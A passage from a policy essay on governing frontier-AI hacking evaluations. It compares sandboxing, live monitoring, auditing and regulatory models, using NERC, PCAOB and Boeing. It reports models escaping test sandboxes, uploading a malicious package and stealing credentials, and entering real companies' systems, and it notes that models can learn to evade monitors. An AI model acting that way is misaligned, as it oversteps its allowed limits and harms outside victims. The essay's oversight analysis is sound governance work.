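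| Network isolation | Tester, in engineering and lost realism | Outsiders, and the tester's own network | Only after an attack | Heartland's divided network | High for having a sandbox, middling for checking it |
| Live monitoring | Tester, in staff, computing and interrupted runs | Outsiders | No | Target's ignored alerts | High for having a monitor, middling for acting on it |
| Approval before a run | Tester, in delay | Tester and outsiders | Only with access to dated records | Responsible Care's signed self-assessments | High on paper |
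| Contractors' duties | Contractor, then developer through higher prices | Developer and outsiders | No, because the contracts are private | Symantec's partners | High for signing, middling for checking |
| Incident reporting | Tester, in embarrassment and legal claims | Victims and other testers | Rarely | DigiNotar's silence | Low, unless the victim already knows |
| Duty to stop | Tester, in lost time | Outsiders, and rivals that keep going | No | FirstEnergy's failure to cut off customers | Low before harm is obvious, high afterwards |

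### Clauses that partly pay for themselves

Testers have their own reasons to use a sandbox. An escaped model could damage their network, and a model that finds the answers online spoils the result. Anthropic also wants outside testers to verify the sandbox's settings before every evaluation. It wants them to have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox and then try to escape, offline, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. These checks are more tedious, and staff will be tempted to skip them when the same test ran safely last week.

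Approval also helps the tester if the approver confirms that the task has a solution, because an impossible task measures little and makes the model more likely to look elsewhere. The approver should read the prompt too. Anthropic now recommends instructions such as "You should not access the internet" over claims such as "You do not have internet access". That claim was false in Irregular's tests, and it gave the models a reason to treat real companies as part of the exercise. But a busy manager could approve dozens of tests without reading any of them.

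Developers can enforce the contractors' clause because contractors need their permission to test unreleased models. Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests such models with reduced hacking safeguards to commit to its practices. Most contractors will probably sign, but Symantec had similar power over its partners and still failed to notice what they were doing. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the open connection to a "misunderstanding" with Irregular. A contract naming the person responsible might have prevented that misunderstanding. Nobody has comparable power over a developer's tests of its own models.

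### Clauses that mostly cost the tester

Anthropic has built a monitor that blocks a suspicious action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. Every false alarm therefore ends a legitimate task, and staff may come to distrust the alarms. When Anthropic used automated monitors to look for flaws in its training tasks, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false positives. A developer could truthfully report that it monitors every test even if its staff override most of the warnings.

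Reporting is the hardest clause to predict, because Anthropic behaved better in July 2026 than the history suggests. It found its three incidents by 24 July, notified the affected organisations on 27 July and published an account on 30 July. In one incident, a model uploaded a malicious package to a public software registry, where it stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and the model stole and used that company's credentials. The affected organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing, so it could probably have kept quiet.

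However, Anthropic began its search only two days after OpenAI's disclosure, when AI companies were under unusual scrutiny. Without a recent scandal, a company has less reason to search its records for attacks that nobody has complained about, and even less reason to publicise a near miss. Anthropic would also have missed the protocol's 24-hour deadline by about two days.

The duty to stop has a similar timing problem. Anthropic halted all its hacking tests the day it found signs of trouble, but the attacks had already happened. A stopping rule would do the most good when staff have only an ambiguous alert, as OpenAI's did in June. Stopping at that point definitely delays the company's work, while the harm it might prevent is uncertain and would fall mostly on someone else. A company that stops alone also gives its competitors a chance to get ahead.

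### When a penalty deters

A company that considers only money will follow a rule if the expected penalty for breaking it is at least as large as the amount the company would save by doing so. The condition is p × F ≥ C, where p is the probability that the company pays the penalty, F is the penalty and C is the saving.

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a developer saves $200,000 by running a series of tests without live monitoring, and the fine for doing so is $1 million. If the developer has a 5% chance of paying the fine, the expected penalty is $50,000, so it expects to gain $150,000 by breaking the rule. If better inspection raises the chance to 20%, the expected penalty equals the saving. At 30%, the expected penalty is $300,000, so paying for monitoring costs less than breaking the rule.

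A standards body could instead leave the chance at 5% and raise the fine to $4 million. But a body that depends on its members may hesitate to impose a fine that large, which would lower p again. p is the chance that inspectors find a breach multiplied by the chance that the body then punishes it. If inspectors find 40% of breaches and the body punishes half of those, p is 20%. If it punishes only one in eight, p falls to 5%, even though inspectors find just as many breaches. NERC's audits had this weakness before 2003.

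The developer would also bear part of the damage from an attack. Suppose monitoring costs $200,000 and would remove a 1% chance of an attack that costs the developer $5 million and outsiders $50 million. The developer's own expected loss is $50,000, too little to justify the monitoring, but the expected loss to everyone is $550,000, well above what the monitoring costs. The expected penalty only has to cover the remaining $150,000, so with p at 20%, a fine of $750,000 would be enough.

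Incident reporting needs much larger penalties because concealment is hard to detect. If a report would cost a company $3 million and a concealed incident has a 10% chance of being discovered, the total cost of being caught has to reach $30 million. The body can lower this figure by waiving its own fine for the original breach when a company reports promptly. If that fine accounts for $2 million of the $3 million, $10 million is enough. NERC similarly counts self-reporting in a company's favour.

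This arithmetic assumes that companies choose to break rules, but nobody chose to leave the connection open in Irregular's tests. A fine could not have deterred that mistake, though it might have made someone check the settings. Penalties should therefore apply to a missing check as well as to an attack. Because attacks are rare, inspectors should be able to look for missing checks without waiting for one, just as NERC's inspectors can measure how close a tree is to a power line before the tree causes a blackout.

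### Four ways to check compliance

Self-reports take little effort, but a company can report only what it knows. Anthropic's first search of its transcripts relied on an AI agent and missed the January incident. Anthropic explained in September that its wider search began with a simple scan for signs of internet access, and that Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts the scan flagged. Anthropic has also had Claude check a draft risk report for omissions and excessive redaction, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Claude had access to internal messages, documents and code, and took 24 minutes. It opened its review by acknowledging that a Claude model was assessing its own maker. A review like this may catch mistakes with little effort, but the company is still reporting on itself.

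An outside auditor would also struggle to find rare attacks by reading transcripts. Only six of the 141,006 transcripts in Anthropic's first search contained attacks, so an auditor who read 1,000 chosen at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing at least one of the six. Checking whether the sandbox had an internet connection would have been a far better use of the auditor's time.

Auditors hired by the companies they evaluate have the weakness that PCI DSS exposed. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compares them to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. A bank that did not get a top rating from one agency could go to another, and the agencies gave top ratings to securities built on risky mortgages. The paper proposes that AI companies pay into a common fund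 and that a separate administrator choose the evaluator. Companies would then pay for inspections without choosing the inspector, as at INPO.

Kalkar and colleagues also want to test the evaluators, an idea borrowed from forensic laboratories, where staff may unknowingly analyse a simulated case. For this protocol, someone could leave a connection open in a sandbox and see whether the auditor finds it. An AI auditor's role is often unclear. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of the literature on AI audits, found that more than half the documents did not specify one.

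METR's reviews of Anthropic in 2026 are the best evidence on outside reviewers who see private material. In May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe by automating research, but found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate to establish this. For example, it noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a no. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on the company's internal report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but removed nothing.

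METR's evaluators saw much more for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but readers did not. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where redactions mattered. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that METR acknowledged readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal", and that Anthropic could decline individual requests for information. Such heavy redaction is not inevitable. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of four companies, states that nothing important to its conclusions was missing except where it said so.

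*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) concludes that it isn't. METR shares a research centre with some AI companies' staff, acknowledges strong social ties to their employees, and has no authority over Anthropic that the company can't revoke. These are serious weaknesses, but METR has published conclusions that Anthropic can't have welcomed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed an early warning threshold. METR's record suggests that an outside reviewer with no power over a company can still be honest about it, but not that the reviewer can make the company act.

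Secrecy should be a smaller problem for a review of test safety than it was for METR's review. METR was assessing how fast Anthropic's research was progressing, which competitors would very much like to know. An auditor of test safety can report that a sandbox had an open connection, or that staff took 40 minutes to stop a test, without revealing much about the model.

Tamper-evident logs would let auditors check the records themselves. Certificate Transparency suggests how they could work:

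1. Before a run, the tester saves a file with the model's version, the permitted targets and the network settings. Software condenses the file into a short code, and the tester sends the code to a public log.
2. The log's operator returns a dated receipt. The code shows nothing about the file's contents, so the tester gives away no secrets.
3. After the run, the tester does the same with the record of what the model did.
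4. An auditor later reads the files in private and recalculates the codes. If anyone has altered a file, its code no longer matches.

The codes can't show that the original file was accurate or that the tester logged every run. Browsers solve the second problem by rejecting unlogged certificates. Unreleased models usually run on the developer's computers, so a developer could similarly refuse to switch off the filters for a contractor until it has a receipt. The developer and the contractor would then each have a record of the run, and an auditor could compare the two records.

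A developer could bypass this system in its own tests. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examined 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict AI models in use, and found commercial technology in operation for 15 of them. But that technology is ready to use only if the company running the model cooperates.

### How the protocol could be captured

Whoever defines a frontier model decides which developers have to follow the protocol. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) includes companies that train frontier models from scratch or significantly extend them, for example by letting them use tools, but acknowledges many other definitions. Under one EU test, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Ansari describes how a developer could stay below such a limit by training a model with 10²⁴ operations and having it make many attempts at each problem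 when in use, which might match the ability of a model trained with 10²⁶. Large developers could also push for a definition that covers a rising competitor but exempts their own older models, even though these can still attack outsiders if testers remove the filters.

Compliance would take a larger share of a small company's revenue. If it cost $2 million a year, again an invented figure, a company with revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.01% of it and a company with $20 million would spend 10%. Large developers might then support expensive rules partly because their rivals can't afford them. Kalkar and colleagues suggest fees that rise with a company's size. Free, shared sandbox software would also help, because a small team shouldn't have to build its own.

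Anyone can download an open-weight model, so a university or a hobbyist can remove its safeguards and run a hacking test without asking the developer. Making the developer responsible for all such tests would effectively ban publishing the model, which some of the developer's competitors might like. It would be fairer to make whoever runs the test responsible, although nobody would know about most of these tests.

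Kalkar and colleagues report that there are few qualified evaluators and that many share friends, professional networks and ideas with the staff of frontier companies. These evaluators may overlook the same dangers as the staff, even if they don't intend to be lenient. The shortage could get worse in 2028, when Illinois begins to require annual outside audits of large frontier developers. Firms that build tests might then start auditing the developers too, much as Trustwave did other business with a client it assessed. Kalkar and colleagues would bar evaluators from selling advice to companies they evaluate, and from evaluating companies in which they or their immediate family hold shares.

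Competition law limits what developers can do together. If the largest developers agreed never to hire a contractor that had broken the protocol, they could destroy its business, and the contractor might sue them as Hydrolevel sued ASME. Anthropic's conditions for its own testers are probably safer legally because Anthropic set them alone. A shared duty to stop testing is legally riskier, since an agreement between competitors to delay tests could look like an agreement to delay products. The clause would be easier to defend if it applied only after specified events and an independent person decided when testing could resume.

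### What is different about AI

Frontier AI, like nuclear power, has few companies, which by Olson's reasoning should make cooperation easier. But nuclear operators mostly served separate regions and could lend one another staff, whereas AI developers compete for the same customers and researchers. AI developers will probably be more willing to warn one another about a faulty sandbox than to lend one another engineers.

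Safety rules also go out of date much faster in AI. The card industry gave companies three years to meet new requirements, but AISI's decision to allow open internet access became dangerous within a few model generations. In spring 2026, Anthropic was producing training tasks faster than it could vet them. It froze changes for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the tasks it was using. A protocol for AI tests would need a review with every major model, and a way to change one clause without reopening the other five.

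Economists could check the chemical industry's promises against public emissions reports. AI tests have no comparable public data, and their transcripts may contain hacking methods or victims' details that should stay private. Developers could still safely publish how many high-risk evaluations they ran, how many had internet access and how many they stopped. Researchers could then compare companies that adopted the protocol with those that did not.

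Measurement is immature in AI, but this affects some clauses more than others. According to AISI, evaluators have not settled how to test a whole AI system, as opposed to the model inside it. In June 2026 a group called Evals-Consensus published guidance based on the Delphi method, a structured way of seeking agreement among experts. The guidance covers how to construct, document, maintain, use and report evaluations, according to *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026). Better agreement on these subjects would help testers judge what a model can do, but an auditor can already check whether a sandbox is closed or a contractor has signed. Live monitoring depends on better measurement because nobody can list in advance every attack that a monitor should recognise.

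The tested model may also look for ways around the rules, unlike the trees that power-line standards cover. Card thieves and certificate forgers did this too, but they were outsiders, whereas AI testers supply the attacker themselves and make it as capable as they can. A sandbox that satisfies every rule may therefore still contain a flaw that only the next model can find. Monitoring can also make models harder to control if training rewards them for evading the monitor. Anthropic had to modify its design to avoid this when it added a monitor to its training tasks.

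## Whether public authorities should take over

A government could make an entire testing protocol compulsory, inspect the tests and punish breaches. No private body can do all three without legal backing. But "taking over" can mean approving a private body's rules, writing the rules or running the tests, and an argument for one of these may not support the others.

### The case for a takeover

Supporters of public control can point out that outsiders bear much of the harm from a failed test but can rarely see a breach, and that no private body can compel every developer to follow its rules.

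A government represents the people a model might attack if it strays outside a test, whereas a developers' association represents developers. Another such attack came to light in September 2026, when Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered three real companies' systems during a hacking test, after guessing credentials it treated as permitted by the test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). But agents also attacked outsiders in tests by AISI, a government body with no product to sell. American law also shields federal agencies from many lawsuits that a company would face. The harm to outsiders is therefore a weak reason to put governments in charge of the tests, though it is a good reason to hold government testers to the same rules as companies.

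The case for public authorities taking over is stronger when breaches are hidden. In May, OpenAI's models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. The European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal incident report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. An authority with a right to inspect could look for such cases itself, as the SEC did when it obtained recordings of Nasdaq dealers' calls.

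That right is of little use without staff who know where to look, and AI companies can usually pay such people more than a government can. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before its new powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A legislature could let an agency charge fees and set its own salaries. People who can confirm that a sandbox is closed are also easier to find than people who can measure what a model can do.

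The strongest argument for public control is that a private body can't make anyone join, while a government can make its rules a condition of selling in its market, even for foreign companies. Critics reply that governments are slow and open to political pressure. NERC and FERC took twelve years to produce a binding standard for keeping power stations from freezing, and a testing rule could be out of date within a year. Governments can also act very fast, but not always well. The US government twice restricted or delayed access to frontier models in the summer of 2026, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* calls "improvised regulation".

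CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, shows how politics can weaken a technical agency. Kahn (2026) reports in *A FINRA for AI?* that the Trump administration replaced its first choice of director because he had once worked for Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after about three months, and nobody gave a reason. Many of the people who know how to test frontier models have worked for a developer, so an administration that rules them out worsens the shortage of experts.

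These arguments support a legal duty to run tests safely and a public right to check, but they don't show that civil servants should write every technical rule or run the tests themselves.

### Four ways to divide the work

| Arrangement | Who writes the rules | Who checks | Who can compel a developer | Older example | Closest AI proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private body alone | Developers | Peers or hired auditors | Nobody, unless a gatekeeper helps | Responsible Care | Standards Authority for Frontier AI, as planned in September |
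| Private body with a public backstop | Private body, with an agency's approval | The body's own staff | The body and the agency | FINRA, NERC | Hassabis's standards body |
| Public rules with private auditors | Public authority | Private auditors | Public authority | Audits of listed companies since 2002 | FRONTIER Act, as first introduced |
| Direct regulator | Public authority | Public staff | Public authority | NRC | Amodei's agency, MONITOR Act |

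A private body could start soonest, and its members could change a rule within weeks. But without a gatekeeper to require compliance, it would depend on members' goodwill to follow the rules that mostly protect outsiders.

A public backstop keeps engineers involved in drafting and lets an agency step in when they refuse to adopt a costly rule. Critics of Hassabis's proposal doubt that FINRA is a good model for this. Kahn reports that Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement, said some large brokerages find an occasional fine of several million dollars cheaper than full compliance. The consultancy SLCG found that FINRA labelled no firms high-risk in the first year after it gained the power to do so, although SLCG thought at least 13 qualified. SLCG advises law firms that specialise in securities cases, so it may be inclined to see misconduct, but its complaint fits FINRA's record with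 repeat offenders. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, objects that the proposal lacks a precise timetable for moving from voluntary to compulsory testing. Hassabis left that move to depend on whether the tests prove effective.

Under public rules with private auditors, the government decides what companies must do and leaves most of the inspection to specialists. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI governance organisation, wants a "competitive market of independent verifiers" who answer for real-world outcomes, according to a statement published by Capitol Releases. If developers could choose their own verifiers, competition would favour lenient ones, as it can under PCI DSS. Judging verifiers by outcomes wouldn't correct this quickly, because attacks on outsiders are so rare that a careless verifier could go years without one. A public authority could assign and test the verifiers,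 much as Kalkar and colleagues propose.

Amodei wants a direct regulator that could, from its first day, block the release of a dangerous model. Like Hassabis's proposed review, a decision at the point of release would come too late to protect outsiders from earlier hacking tests, so the regulator would also have to oversee the test environments. Representative Lori Trahan's *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”* quotes Nicholas Garcia of the consumer group Public Knowledge, who wants binding rules that apply while companies are still developing their models. Such rules would come closer to addressing the risk that testing poses to outsiders.

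Sam Altman of OpenAI has called for an American-led international forum modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The forum would certify countries, companies and safety standards, and use access to frontier models and markets as leverage. It could sit above any of the four arrangements, and would help with developers that no single government can reach. Its leverage would be weakest over a country that can build its own frontier models.

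In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy set out five questions that any FINRA-style body would have to settle:

- Independence: how to stop the companies that pay for the body from influencing it. Even a public majority on the board may drift towards industry as its members' interests change.
- National security: how to protect findings that are themselves dangerous. A body with early access to every developer's models would be a prime target for spies.
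- Legitimacy: why allies should accept an American body funded by industry, and why the public should trust one that ignores its worries about jobs and privacy.
- Access and talent: how to guarantee access to models, which companies now grant release by release under confidentiality agreements, and where to find enough skilled testers.
- Measurement: how to certify systems that keep changing, when no settled science of testing them exists.

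Making the body public would help most with independence and guaranteed access. A government agency would face the same shortage of skilled people and the same scientific problems, and foreign governments might trust it even less. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy would therefore separate three jobs: writing safety specifications, building shared testing tools and evaluating models. AI companies could pay for the tools but not for the specifications. This division would suit test safety, because a company could help pay for a secure sandbox without deciding what counts as secure.

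### Accountants after Enron

American accountants used to inspect one another, somewhat as nuclear operators do. Every three years, a firm that audited listed companies had another firm review its work, and it could choose the reviewer. None of the largest firms ever failed a review. In December 2001 the energy trader Enron collapsed after hiding large debts. In 2000 its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services. Deloitte reviewed Andersen at about the time of the collapse and passed it.

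In June 2002 WorldCom, a client of the audit firm Arthur Andersen, admitted to a huge accounting fraud. The next month Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the auditors of listed companies. The PCAOB is legally a private non-profit, but the SEC appoints its members and approves its rules and budget. Listed companies fund it through a compulsory levy, so audit firms can't threaten to withhold funding. The board inspects the largest firms every year and can pay its staff more than civil servants earn.

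Its inspectors have been much stricter than the old reviewers. In 2024 they found that auditors had lacked enough evidence for their opinions in 39% of the audits examined, down from 46% in 2023. Inspectors concentrate on risky audits, so the share across all audits is probably lower. These figures can't show how much audits have improved since 2002, because nobody measured audits the same way before then. Companies still choose and pay their own auditors, but the Act gave the choice to a committee of independent directors, required the partners in charge of an audit to rotate, and banned auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit.

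The PCAOB's need for experts gave audit firms a new way to cheat. KPMG, one of the four largest, hired people from the board and obtained confidential lists of the audits inspectors planned to examine. In 2019 it paid $50 million to settle SEC charges over this and over cheating by its staff on exams. An AI inspectorate that relied on surprise visits would need rules on when its staff could go to work for a developer.

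The levy kept the firms the board inspects from threatening its income, but the SEC's control left its leaders exposed to changes of government. In 2017 the SEC replaced every board member. Jay Clayton, the SEC's chairman at the time, now leads the White House's Super Intelligence Force. In 2021, under a new president, the SEC removed the PCAOB's chair and invited candidates for all five seats. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have moved the board's work into the SEC. The PCAOB survived because the Senate's parliamentarian ruled that the provision didn't belong in such a bill, but its chair, Erica Williams, left that July at the request of the SEC's new chairman.

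### Boeing's employees as government inspectors

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies American aircraft and is Amodei's model. It has never had enough engineers to check everything itself, so it authorises manufacturers' employees to approve much of the work on its behalf. Its acting head told the Senate in March 2019 that doing without them would take about 10,000 more staff and $1.8 billion. The FAA once appointed these employees, and they reported to it. Under the system Boeing adopted in 2009, Boeing selected them and they reported to Boeing managers.

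Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a faulty sensor caused a flight-control program called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful during development, and the FAA did not fully understand the change when it left much of the approval work to Boeing.

A House committee's 2020 report found that some Boeing employees acting for the FAA knew about a worrying 2012 simulator test but did not tell the agency. In the test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of the Boeing employees in this role who responded perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it.

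The FAA had delegated work for decades while flying became much safer, so delegation alone doesn't explain the 737 MAX crashes. The greater danger was that Boeing's managers controlled the people who were supposed to check Boeing. The FAA also made a serious mistake after the first crash. Its analysts estimated that the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed MCAS, but the agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a solution.

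Congress kept delegation but tightened it in December 2020, giving the FAA a say in who acts on its behalf and protecting those people from interference. After the crashes, the FAA took over issuing the final airworthiness certificate for each new 737 MAX. In September 2025, the agency let Boeing resume issuing some of these certificates, in alternate weeks.

An AI regulator with too few experts would probably also delegate, and might let a developer's security staff certify the developer's own sandboxes. Those employees would need a way to report directly to the regulator and protection from dismissal for doing so. The regulator would also need enough of its own engineers to notice when a developer had changed something important.

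### The American proposals

No federal law yet specifies how AI companies must run high-risk evaluations. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Some state law comes closer. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models (Pistillo, 2025, *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*).

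A bipartisan group introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House on 23 July. The bill would require independent audits and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger developers. The original version would also have set uniform national standards to avoid differing state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

By early December it was one of three major proposals in Congress, which Transformer compares in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ in what else they would require:

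- The revised FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require the government's approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft with one Republican supporter, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

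The SAFE AI Act comes closest to addressing the failures of 2026. It would reverse Boeing's arrangement by placing evaluators inside the company who are public employees and answer to the government. They could still grow too friendly with the people they saw every day, so the regulator would do well to rotate them. Liability would also give the developer a financial reason to monitor. In the previous section's invented example, full liability would raise the developer's expected loss from $50,000 to $550,000, well above the $200,000 cost of monitoring. But this works only if victims discover the attack and can prove who was responsible, so the law would also need a strict reporting duty.

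Anthropic has circulated a weaker draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October. Evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. That power is much narrower than Amodei's call for an FAA for AI would suggest. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face would probably fall far short of the threshold. The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic called that wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

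### Europe's powers and the research exemption

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act against developers of the most capable models. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales and restrict or recall its models on the European market.

OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents about the summer's incidents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the Office's first requests to leading developers asked, among other things, whether models run in environments they can't break out of. On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commission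 was still studying the two companies' answers. Formal investigations could begin that month or be delayed until January.

The companies may be able to argue that the Act doesn't cover their tests. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market or into service. The exemption doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines that as a planned trial outside the laboratory. A model that escapes from a sandbox reaches the real world without anyone having planned a trial. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around the moment a product enters the market, and that experts disagree on how it applies to models still in testing.

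The Commission maintains that a developer's duty to assess and reduce serious risks covers a model's whole life, starting with its main training run. Article 55 partly supports this view, because it mentions risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. One way to reconcile the two articles is to hold a company that sells a model in Europe responsible for how it tested that model earlier. This reading would do less to cover models the company never releases.

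Pistillo, of the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, argues that the Act may also cover some unreleased models. A model arguably counts as being on the market if a company builds it into a system and uses that system internally in the EU. Article 2(6) exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research, but Pistillo considers this exemption narrow and suggests that it does not cover research aimed at improving a product.

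Pistillo looks for guidance in the EU's chemicals law, which defines scientific research partly as work done "under controlled conditions". By that standard, a hacking test with a leaking sandbox would be hard to defend as research. But he wrote before the 2026 incidents, and he warns that it is unclear how far the comparison with chemicals applies.

The reporting duty is also uncertain. Developers must report serious incidents without undue delay, but according to Euractiv the Act isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident has to be. OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face break-in. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* that the Act required this report but may not require one for similar incidents later.

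Even if the Commission wins the argument over testing, a recall would be a poor remedy. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that a company can say it has shut down the offending model and moved to another. He suggested that regulators clarify what they can require of a developer after an incident, which might include restricting a model's internet access until the developer fixes the problem.
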